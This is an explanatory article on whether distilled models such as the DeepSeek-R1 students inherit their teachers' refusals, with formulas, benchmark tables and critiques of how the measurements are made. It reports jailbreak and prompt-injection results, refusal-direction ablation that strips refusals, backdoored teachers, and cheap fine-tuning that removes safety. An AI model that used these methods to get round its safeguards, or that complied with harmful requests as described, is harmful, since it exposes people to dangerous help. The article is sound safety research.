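# Whether distilled AI models inherit their teacher's refusals and safety behavior

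## How distillation copies behavior, and how inheritance of refusals is tested

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student before this training is called the starting model, or often the base model in papers. Developers use distillation mostly to get a small, cheap model with much of the skill of a large one. A company can also use it to copy a competitor's model that it can access only through a paid interface.

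Developers also train most chat models to refuse some requests, so a user who asks for working ransomware will usually be refused. Whether a student learns to refuse along with learning the teacher's skills depends on the text it is trained on and on where the teacher's safety behavior is located. A researcher's finding also depends, more than one might expect, on which other model the student is compared with.

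### Three forms of distillation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ a response of $L$ tokens, and $y_{<n}$ the part of the response before token $n$. The teacher gives token $y_n$ the probability $p_T(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)$. The student gives it $p_S^\theta(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)$, where $\theta$ is the student's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to lower a loss. The loss is a formula for how far the student is from its target. The formulas below follow *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), with slightly simpler notation.

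In response-based distillation the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them:

$$L_{\text{response}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[-\sum_{n=1}^{L} \log p_S^\theta(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $x$ from the training set $X$ and the answers $y$ that the teacher writes to them. Each term is zero if the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) with examples written by a model. It needs only the teacher's text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had to use this method in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* because they could not get probabilities from their teacher,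 OpenAI's o1-mini.

Logit-based distillation uses those probabilities. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes them.) The student tries to match the teacher's whole distribution at each position of a fixed set of texts:

$$L_{\text{logit}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim (X,Y)}\Big[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} D_{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid y_{<n}, x)\,\|\,p_S^\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<n}, x)\big)\Big]$$

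Here $(X,Y)$ is a set of prompts paired with responses written by either people or the teacher. The KL divergence $D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$ sums over every token $c$ in the vocabulary and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a teacher opens its answer to a borderline request with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time. The student sees only one of these openings in a single sampled answer, but it can learn the probabilities of both from the logits.

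Whether a student inherits a refusal can depend on whether it trains on the teacher's logits or only on sampled text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers with a planted backdoor, a refusal that only a particular trigger sets off. Students trained on sampled text refused 1.72% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the 2.19% of their starting models, while students trained on logits averaged 20.47%. In one setting, a Gemma-4B student refused 85.5% with logits and 1.5% with text. Ordinary refusals of harmful requests may transfer differently from a planted one. Still, a result from a lab that has the teacher's logits can't be assumed to apply to someone copying a closed model through its interface.

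On-policy distillation changes who writes the text:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S^\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} D_{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid y_{<n}, x)\,\|\,p_S^\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<n}, x)\big)\Big]$$

The student now writes $y$ itself and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. Training treats the sampled text as fixed and adjusts only the probabilities along it. This method is meant to fix a mismatch between training and use. A student trained on the teacher's text must, in use, continue from its own partial answers, which contain mistakes the teacher would never have made. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the older methods to watching a grandmaster, whose strong moves come in positions that a novice rarely reaches, and the on-policy method to having a teacher grade each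 of one's own moves. Many versions swap the two distributions inside $D_{KL}$, giving the "reverse" KL, which pushes the student away from tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

The on-policy form has spread quickly. Fu, Huang and colleagues see a shift toward it in the public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, all Chinese models. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) already covers variants with several teachers and variants for agents. Developers also combine losses. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) give half the weight to matching reference answers and half to matching the teacher's probabilities.

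### What the loss leaves open

Every term in these formulas starts from a prompt $x$ in the training set $X$. If $X$ holds 50,000 programming problems and the teacher's solutions to them, no term involves a request for ransomware. Two students could then reach the same loss even if one refuses every harmful request and the other refuses none. Logits give more detail at each token, and on-policy training covers the student's own mistakes, but both methods still use prompts from $X$.

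Refusals can still change, because a model uses one set of weights for everything. An adjustment that improves its code may also shift its response to a harmful request, in a direction that the loss does not determine. Teaching refusals directly therefore requires harmful prompts in $X$ and a teacher that declines them. Without those, any change in refusals is a side effect. It may be degradation that any further training would cause, or it may depend on which teacher wrote the solutions, as in subliminal learning, where a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait.

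### Where safety behavior sits

Part of a model's safety behavior is in its weights. Once a model has learned language, developers train it further on examples of declining harmful requests, or reward it for declining them. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the result of this training inside 13 open-weight chat models (ones anyone can download) with up to 72 billion parameters.

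As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that one can treat as points in a space of many dimensions. For each model the researchers averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions, averaged them again over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted. They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the difference vector $\mathbf{r}$ that worked best on further prompts. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ as that vector scaled to length one, they could remove its component from any activation $\mathbf{x}$:

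$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$$

The models largely stopped refusing when the component was removed. When $\mathbf{r}$ was added, they refused harmless requests too. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. An equivalent edit to the weights makes the removal permanent, without retraining or harmful examples. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, that edit raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model's attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, from 7.0% to 79.2%.

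Later work complicates the 2024 result. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues found that models represent "this is harmful" separately from "refuse this". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals and found them distinct, with safety refusals clustering apart from refusals such as "I lack the ability to do that". But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal). The 2024 finding that still matters for distillation is that editing a small part of a model's internal activity can remove most refusals and leave most skill in place, so there is no reason to expect a student model that inherits its teacher's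 skill to inherit its refusals too.

The rest of a commercial model's safety behavior comes from safeguards outside its weights: filters on requests and answers, monitors, and checks on accounts. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish classifiers that suppress an answer after the model has written it from training that changes the model itself. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated safety grading, left closed models out partly because sending them harmful queries often got the researchers' accounts suspended. A student doesn't inherit these external safeguards, because distillation changes the student's weights while the safeguards stay with the provider. If a filter's stock message ends up in the training data, the student may learn to imitate it, but the refusal then comes from the student's weights rather than from a filter. A fair test of inheritance would therefore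 compare the student and teacher without external safeguards, but outsiders usually can't access the teacher that way.

### Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals too

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning can easily damage refusals trained into a model's weights. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and tested them on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the "harmfulness rate" was the share that got a 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost under $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

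The results for the harmless datasets are the ones relevant to distillation. One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common collection of instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. With Dolly, a similar collection, the rates rose from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes, neither of which requires a teacher model: the model may forget its earlier safety training, or training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness.

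When a distilled model refuses less than it used to, the teacher may not be the cause. In a rare side-by-side comparison, Budathoki and colleagues trained three small chat models on Dolly twice, once by plain fine-tuning on the reference answers and once with a larger teacher's probabilities added. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, for training in the usual chat format.

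| Student | Test | Starting model | Plain fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

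Every rate rose under both kinds of training. Distillation did more damage than plain fine-tuning in three of the six rows and slightly less in the other three, so the teacher can't account for most of the damage. Formatting had a larger effect. The distilled Gemma reached 51.4% on SORRY-Bench with the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, but only 19.2% when Budathoki and colleagues removed them.

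They also measured the refusal direction before and after distillation. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, distillation in the chat format left Gemma's direction at 0.53, Qwen's at 0.54 and Llama's at 0.75, while the format without markers left all three at 0.97 or above. This fits the idea that training shifts the refusal direction, but not perfectly. In the chat format, Llama's direction moved least and still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as before, yet its HarmBench rate more than tripled.

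### Comparing teacher, starting model and student

A student can be more permissive than its teacher, meaning that it complies with more harmful requests, or more permissive than it was before distillation. People tend to confuse these two claims, but one can be true when the other is false, as two invented cases show.

Suppose a starting model with little refusal training gives harmful answers to 300 of 500 harmful prompts (60%), while the teacher does so for 25 (5%). After distillation from that teacher, the starting model becomes the student and gives harmful answers to 100 (20%). Distillation has made the model much safer, but it still gives harmful answers four times as often as the teacher. Someone who tested only the teacher and the student would wrongly conclude that distillation removes safety behavior.

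In a second case, the student still fails on 20% of prompts, but the starting model is a chat model with strong safeguards that fails on 20 prompts (4%), and the teacher fails on 225 (45%). Distillation has made the student fail five times as often as it did before, even though it fails less than half as often as its teacher.

All three numbers together still don't show whether the student *inherited* anything. The rise from 4% to 20% could come from the teacher's influence or from the weakening of safety behavior that Qi and colleagues found without a teacher. To tell these apart, a researcher needs a control student, trained on the same prompts in the same way but with a different teacher. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) train one student on answers from an intact teacher and others on answers from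 the same teacher with its refusal direction suppressed. They then divide the difference in attack success rate between the students by the difference between the teachers. A ratio of 0 means that none of the teachers' difference passed to the students, and 1 means that all of it did.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, also report results for the untrained student. They altered one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people for the sake of a task and another to avoid them, and used the unaltered model as a third teacher. In their on-policy experiment, a Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 35.5% of workplace scenarios after training with the unaltered teacher and in 28.4% after training with the harm-accepting one. Only the teacher differed, so the teacher caused the seven-point gap. In their main experiments, where students learned from the teachers' text, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores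 showed no consistent ordering by teacher. A model's willingness to accept harm on the job evidently need not match its readiness to answer harmful requests, so a test of one is poor evidence about the other.

### How the measurements go wrong

Almost every number in this field comes from an automated judge, a model that labels each answer harmful or not. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked such judges against 6,642 human labels. The researchers sent four open-weight models harmful requests, some plainly worded and some reworked as attacks, and kept the answers that a first judge flagged as harmful. On a sample of these with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. The accuracy of HarmBench's judge fell as low as 45% on one model's answers to plain requests. The sample was hard by design because the first judge had screened out the obvious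 refusals, so these error rates don't apply to published labels in general. The results still show that people need to check a judge's "harmful" verdicts.

Budathoki and colleagues, whose HarmBench figures come from that same judge, argue that a fixed judge keeps comparisons within a benchmark consistent. This argument is weaker for distillation, because a student learns its teacher's style, and the judge's errors may change between the starting model and the student as a result. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of answers could raise a judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful answers it passes as safe, by up to 0.24. If half of a student's answers were harmful, a shift of that size would lower its measured rate of harmful answers by 12 percentage points. Counting apologies can't replace the judge, because an answer can lack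 phrases such as "I'm sorry" and still contain nothing harmful. Arditi and colleagues searched for such phrases but added a separate harmfulness score for this reason.

Small prompt sets add further uncertainty. König and colleagues used 100 prompts and reported a 95% confidence interval of 17.5% to 34.3% for one student's attack success rate of 25%. That is clearly above their control student's 2%, but many reported changes are much smaller. By the same formula, with 100 prompts, a starting model at 5% and a student at 10% have intervals of roughly 2% to 11% and 6% to 17%, so the apparent doubling could be due to chance.

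A model can also seem safe because it is too weak to give harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues' judge could label answers "invalid" if they were incoherent or off topic. In Swahili, 87% of the answers from their Qwen3-8B starting model were invalid. After distillation, the invalid share in languages missing from the training data fell by about 10%, and the unsafe share rose by a similar amount. The student had become more fluent, but comparing only unsafe answers before and after distillation would make this look like a loss of safety. Conversely, a model can look safer because it has lost ability. Qi and colleagues found that harmfulness rates did not keep rising with longer training, and they suspect this is because overfitted models had become worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

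Some researchers try to measure willingness and ability separately. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) multiplies how often a model responds to dangerous questions by a proxy for its dangerous knowledge, based on its answers to harmless questions on related subjects. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares how much help two models give, using only prompts that both answered unsafely. The distinction matters most for hacking, because a student model that has just learned to program may start producing working malware even if it is no more willing to try than before.

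Finally, the comparison may use the wrong starting model. Developers often publish a model in several versions, such as a raw version that has only learned language, a chat version with refusal training, and perhaps one specialized in mathematics. If a student was trained from the raw version but a tester compares it with the chat version, distillation will wrongly appear to have removed refusals that the student never had. This problem arises with the students that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1, because they were built from several kinds of starting model. Test conditions can also mislead. After its refusal direction was edited out, Llama-2 7B had an attack success rate of 22.6% with its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) and 79.9% without it, so a student tested without a system prompt is not comparable to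 a starting model tested with one.

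## The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. It also distilled R1 into six students with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Security firms began testing these models within days, and several testers concluded that distillation makes models less safe. The evidence mostly supports that conclusion for the largest student, at least in English. The fullest comparison covering the other five compares them with the wrong starting models.

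### How DeepSeek trained the students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built R1 in stages. The researchers first fine-tuned the raw version of the company's V3 model on a few thousand worked examples. Then they applied reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting unfinished R1 wrote several solutions to each of a large set of reasoning problems, and the researchers kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. They added about 200,000 samples covering writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, some of them from V3's own training data.

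To finish R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base version of V3 on the 800,000 samples and then ran a second round of reinforcement learning. It made the students by fine-tuning six open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba on the same samples, for two or three passes each, with no reinforcement learning afterward.

DeepSeek describes safety training for R1 only in the second round of reinforcement learning, during the last 400 of 1,700 steps. This training used a reward model (a model that scores answers) trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Neither the distilled models nor the unfinished version of R1 that wrote their reasoning samples had this training. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), which examines two of the distilled models, also finds no documented safety training for them.

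A student that is less safe than the finished R1 may simply resemble the unfinished R1, which these testers did not include. They treat the finished R1 as the teacher, and DeepSeek also describes the training samples as R1's.

The students also had few chances to learn refusals from the samples. Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the samples. DeepSeek mentions no harmful requests in its description of the general samples, although the part reused from V3 may have contained some.

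The differences between the students' starting models matter even more. DeepSeek lists five of the six as versions without instruction training: Qwen2.5-Math in two sizes, Qwen2.5 in two larger sizes, and Llama-3.1-8B. Only the 70-billion-parameter student started from a chat model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so it was the only one with a chat model's refusals to lose.

The students did learn much of R1's skill. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the Llama 70B student solved 57.5%, compared with 65.9% for R1 and 32.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

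### How safe R1 was without its filter

DeepSeek's researchers tested R1 with and without the external "risk control system" used on the company's own service. This system checks each user message against a keyword list. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a set of safety standards, and V3's assessment determines whether the service retracts the answer.

The main test had 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. GPT-4o judged the answers. The researchers then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They drew these from a collection of 2,232 templates.

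| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% |
| V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% |

DeepSeek describes the safety of R1's weights as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, which is fair for plain questions. Under jailbreaks, R1 did far worse than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o had the benefit of whatever filters OpenAI runs around it. R1's weights alone gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of questions about illegal activity, which include cybercrime, and the filter cut the figure to 6.6%. DeepSeek's claim that R1 handles these questions exceptionally well is therefore true only with the filter.

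The gap was wider still on HarmBench, where R1 scored 89.3% for safety with risk control and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributes the low score to copyright questions, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 didn't refuse. Hiding the reasoning trace also raised the score without risk control to 58.0%, so a good deal of the unsafe material was in the trace and not in the final answer.

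People who download R1 or one of its distilled models don't get this filter, although DeepSeek advises them to build their own. The distilled models should therefore be compared with the unfiltered R1, which gave unsafe answers to a quarter of the questions.

### The largest student, its starting model and R1

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* provides the clearest evidence of what distillation did. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested the Llama 70B student, its starting model Llama 3.3, and R1, and added V3 and OpenAI's o3-mini for comparison. This student began as a chat model, so the before-and-after comparison is sound.

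The first of the four main tests, AirBench, has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The cyberattack test has 377 requests for help, each with a different attack technique. In the code interpreter test, 500 prompts try to get a model to misuse a tool that runs code, for instance by running malicious programs or breaking out of the restricted environment. In the spear-phishing test, the researchers told each model to trick another model, playing the victim, in a conversation of several turns. They counted a conversation as safe only if the model never attacked. GPT-4o was the judge. The table gives safety rates, so higher is safer.

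| Test | Llama 3.3 (starting model) | Llama 70B student | R1 (teacher) | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
| Cyberattack prompts | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
| Code interpreter abuse | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| Spear phishing | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |

The student was less safe than its starting model on all four tests, though the drops aren't equally convincing. AirBench has thousands of prompts, so a fall of seven points is unlikely to be chance, and the fall of 27 points on code interpreter abuse is very large. On the cyberattack prompts, the rates amount to 102 safe responses for Llama 3.3 and 84 for the student, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop on phishing could only be small, because Llama 3.3 held back in just 8 of 200 conversations.

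The comparison with R1 is more mixed. The student was less safe than R1 on AirBench and on code interpreter abuse, and neither model held back in any phishing conversation. But on the cyberattack prompts, the student gave 84 safe responses and R1 gave 28. The starting model did at least as well as the student on these prompts, so the student's advantage over R1 did not come from distillation.

The student scored between Llama 3.3 and R1 on the cyberattack prompts, as expected if distillation had moved it part of the way from Llama toward R1. But it scored below both models on AirBench and code interpreter abuse, so imitating the finished R1 can't fully explain its scores. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning itself weakened Llama's refusals, as Qi and colleagues found with ordinary fine-tuning. The student may also have been imitating the unfinished R1. The study had no control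 student to distinguish between these explanations.

The results of two tests with deliberate attacks look more like inheritance. Jailbreaks succeeded 82.1% of the time on Llama 3.3, 74.6% on the student and 73.9% on R1. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions meant to make a model abandon its task. These attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time on Llama 3.3, 39.0% on the student and 40.2% on R1. Distillation thus made the student less vulnerable to jailbreaks but more vulnerable to prompt injection, and both of its rates were within two percentage points of R1's.

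The jailbreak result also contradicts the researchers' conclusion that distillation compromised safety in every test, but the reported number may be unreliable. Other figures in the same paper imply attack success rates of 71.3% for the student and 66.8% for R1, which would leave the student further from its teacher but still safer than Llama 3.3. It is also unclear whether R1 in particular was responsible for the improvement over Llama 3.3. Zhou and colleagues saw cases in which reasoning models noticed a danger while working through a jailbreak, and a student of another reasoning model might learn to do the same.

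The student almost certainly did get its way of refusing from the R1 samples. When models such as Llama 3.3 refuse, they usually do so immediately. R1 and its student reason first, and refuse if the reasoning trace leads to the conclusion that the request is unsafe. If safety never comes up in the trace, they answer.

Because these models write out their reasoning, a user can get harmful material from the trace even when the final answer is a refusal. When Zhou and colleagues judged the student's traces separately, the safety rate on AirBench was 40.4%, against 46.0% for the final answers, and on code interpreter abuse it was 35.0% against 43.2%. In one example, the model was asked to infiltrate the United Nations' computer networks, and its trace discussed phishing emails and compromised suppliers before the model apologized and declined.

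Although the student was more permissive, it was no more willing to answer harmless questions. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that can look unsafe, Llama 3.3 complied fully with 96.8%, the student with 94.8% and R1 with 96.0%. The student complied with five fewer prompts than Llama 3.3, its starting model. That difference is too small to show that over-refusal rose, but there is no sign that it fell. In one failure, the student responded to a question about Harry Potter's criminal history by saying that it had no access to internal company information.

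### More useful answers to harmful requests

Zhou and colleagues also measured how helpful the unsafe answers were. They used two reward models to rate answers to AirBench prompts that both models in a pair had answered unsafely. The student's answers scored higher than Llama 3.3's, and R1's scored higher than V3's. They found that the reasoning models usually wrote more detailed and better organized answers.

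The phishing test supports the same conclusion. Llama 3.3 scored each attacker from 0 to 5 on persuasion, rapport and argument. The averages were 1.61 for Llama 3.3, 1.96 for the student and 2.89 for R1. All three attacked in at least 96% of conversations, so differences in willingness explain little of these gaps. The student's gain over Llama 3.3 was about a quarter of R1's, and came mainly from building rapport better. o3-mini averaged only 0.15, but it hardly ever attacked, so its score is a poor measure of its skill.

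These measures are indirect. A reward model rates how helpful an answer appears, not whether its instructions would work, and the phishing victim was also a model. Still, DeepSeek's researchers have a similar concern about R1 itself, warning that jailbreaks can get it to produce dangerous plans and that its reasoning makes those plans more feasible.

### China Unicom's tests of all six students

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecommunications company China Unicom tested all the students in Chinese, using two tasks from the CHiSafetyBench benchmark. The first task has multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content, and the second has risky questions about discrimination and social values that a model should decline. For the second task, they reported a refusal rate, a harm rate (the share of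 harmful replies) and a "responsibility rate", which credits a model for offering positive guidance. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the model the researchers used as the "before" case.

| Student | "Before" model | Refusal rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
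| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

The researchers concluded that distillation generally degrades safety. On average, the refusal rate fell from 60.7% to 59.4%, the responsibility rate from 55.6% to 50.7%, and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 76.2% to 74.0%. But harm rates also fell for four of the six students, and the average dropped from 5.6% to 3.1%, so the students aren't obviously less safe overall.

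The larger problem is that every model in the "before" column is an Instruct version, while DeepSeek's list shows that five of the students started from versions without Instruct training. For those five, the comparison can't show what distillation did. In the table, the 14B student appears to have gone from no harmful replies to a few, and its accuracy at recognizing risks appears to have dropped from 91.6% to 81.9%. But the researchers' figures don't rule out that its actual starting model would have scored worse than the student on both measures, which would mean that distillation improved its safety.

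That leaves the Llama 70B student as the only true before-and-after pair, and its harm rate halved. The percentages fit a test of 463 questions, so harmful replies fell from 32 to 16, while refusals rose from 243 to 255. Not every measure improved. Refusals of questions about values rose from 72.2% to 81.2%, but refusals of questions about discrimination fell from 25.9% to 19.8%, and accuracy at recognizing risks fell by about five percentage points.

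Zhou and colleagues had found the same student less safe than the same starting model on four tests. Both results can be right, since Zhou's team used English requests for help with attacks and other misconduct, while Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom used Chinese questions about prejudice and values. Zhang's team suggests that Llama models had seen little Chinese, and that the Chinese text among the 800,000 samples helped the student understand and decline such questions. If so, part of the apparent safety gain is a gain in language ability. Either way, the measured change in this student's safety depended on the test.

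The China Unicom researchers give one set of averages for the six students and another for the students plus their teacher, R1. Working back from these, R1 had a refusal rate of about 67.6% and a harm rate of about 0.7%. In Chinese, all six students refused less often than R1 and gave harmful replies more often, although the 32B student came close on harm, at 0.9%. Yet R1 got only about 71% of the multiple-choice questions right, and four of its students did better, so a model's ability to label content as risky is evidently a poor guide to whether it will refuse.

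### Which model the security firms tested

Much of the alarm about DeepSeek in early 2025 came from security firms that attack models to find their weaknesses. People often cite these firms' reports in arguments about distillation, but some of the reports describe tests of R1, the teacher model.

In the most widely reported test, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated jailbreaking program on R1 with 50 prompts from HarmBench, and it succeeded on all 50. Fortune (2025) reported a 26% success rate against OpenAI's o1-preview in the same test. Cisco's researchers suggested that DeepSeek's training methods, including distillation, may have compromised R1's safety. Their test can't support that because it included neither a student nor a starting model. Gizmodo reported that Meta's Llama 3.1, which was not distilled from R1, failed 96% of the time, so a failure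 rate near 100% was not unique to DeepSeek.

Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) also names R1 as the model tested. The company, which sells AI security products, found R1 eleven times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output. TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* added that 78% of the firm's cybersecurity tests got R1 to produce insecure or malicious code. The article also included a post by Enkrypt AI saying that distilled models are easier to jailbreak and manipulate. The R1 results are not evidence for that claim because R1 is not one of the distilled models, though a reader could easily take them as evidence.

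Later in 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an evaluation of R1, an updated R1 and V3.1. It noted security shortcomings, but again in full models, not students. Full-size DeepSeek models have remained easy to attack. *Security Stress Test*, by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time.

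The security firm Qualys (2025) tested the Llama 8B student but published the results under a headline about "DeepSeek". The student failed 58% of the jailbreak tests and 61% of 891 other assessments, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Fails 58% of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI*. These failure rates are high for anyone thinking of deploying the model, but they don't show where the weakness came from without matching figures for R1 or the raw Llama-3.1-8B.

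INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University, and the company LatticeFlow compared the Llama 8B and Qwen 14B students with their base models, using technical checks derived from the European Union's AI Act. Both students were easier to hijack, or divert from a task, than their base models. They were also more likely to leak confidential instructions and more biased, but less likely to produce toxic text. INSAIT's announcement doesn't specify whether the base models were raw or chat versions, so this comparison may have the same flaw as China Unicom's. Even so, its results on hijacking and toxicity match what Zhou and colleagues found for the 70B student, which was easier to hijack than Llama 3.3 but 11 points safer on AirBench's hate and toxicity prompts.

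CrowdStrike tested both R1 and its Llama 70B student. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that R1's patterns of writing insecure code largely carried over to the student, often in a more extreme form.

### Retraining the students to refuse

If the students are permissive mainly because nobody trained them to refuse after distillation, a modest amount of such training should help. China Unicom's researchers tried this on all six students and on R1. They assembled about 50,000 samples, one sixteenth as many as DeepSeek used for distillation. Some dealt with risky subjects such as discrimination and infringement of rights. The rest were worked reasoning problems, included so that the models would keep their reasoning skill while learning to refuse. The researchers then fine-tuned all of each model's weights on this mixture.

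Across the six students, the average refusal rate rose from 59.4% to 66.9% and the harm rate fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Accuracy at recognizing risks rose from 74.0% to 83.1%, above the average for the Instruct models in the "before" column. R1 improved more than any student in its refusal rate, by 13.4 points, which suggests that the teacher also had too little safety training. (The researchers state an average gain in refusals of 18.39 points for all seven models, but their own table shows a rise from 60.54% to 68.93%, which is 8.39 points.)

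The student models lost little skill. Their scores on LiveCodeBench fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. The largest drop on MATH-500, a mathematics test, was 3.1 points, and one student gained 5 points on a set of hard science questions.

The repaired models may be less safe than these gains suggest. The new samples covered some of the same subjects as the benchmark, and the evaluation included neither jailbreaks nor harmless requests. A model that had just become more likely to refuse anything sensitive would also have done well on the refusal questions.

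Enkrypt AI made a similar repair to the Llama 8B student, using a method that generates 51,000 prompts in more than 1,500 categories of harm. Enkrypt AI (2025) reported that the student's risk of giving harmful information fell by 99%, its risk of writing insecure code by 77%, and its overall risk by 47%. Its score on a general knowledge test rose slightly, from 44.71 to 46.43. The company tested its own product, and it also confused the student with the teacher, writing that the retraining had lifted "DeepSeek R1" from 69th to 12th place on its safety leaderboard, though R1 itself had not changed.

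Still, two independent teams made distilled models much safer by training them on about 50,000 samples, with little loss of skill. Zhou and colleagues also recommend further safety training after a model has learned to reason by distillation. DeepSeek had not used any reinforcement learning on the students, saying that it only wanted to demonstrate distillation.

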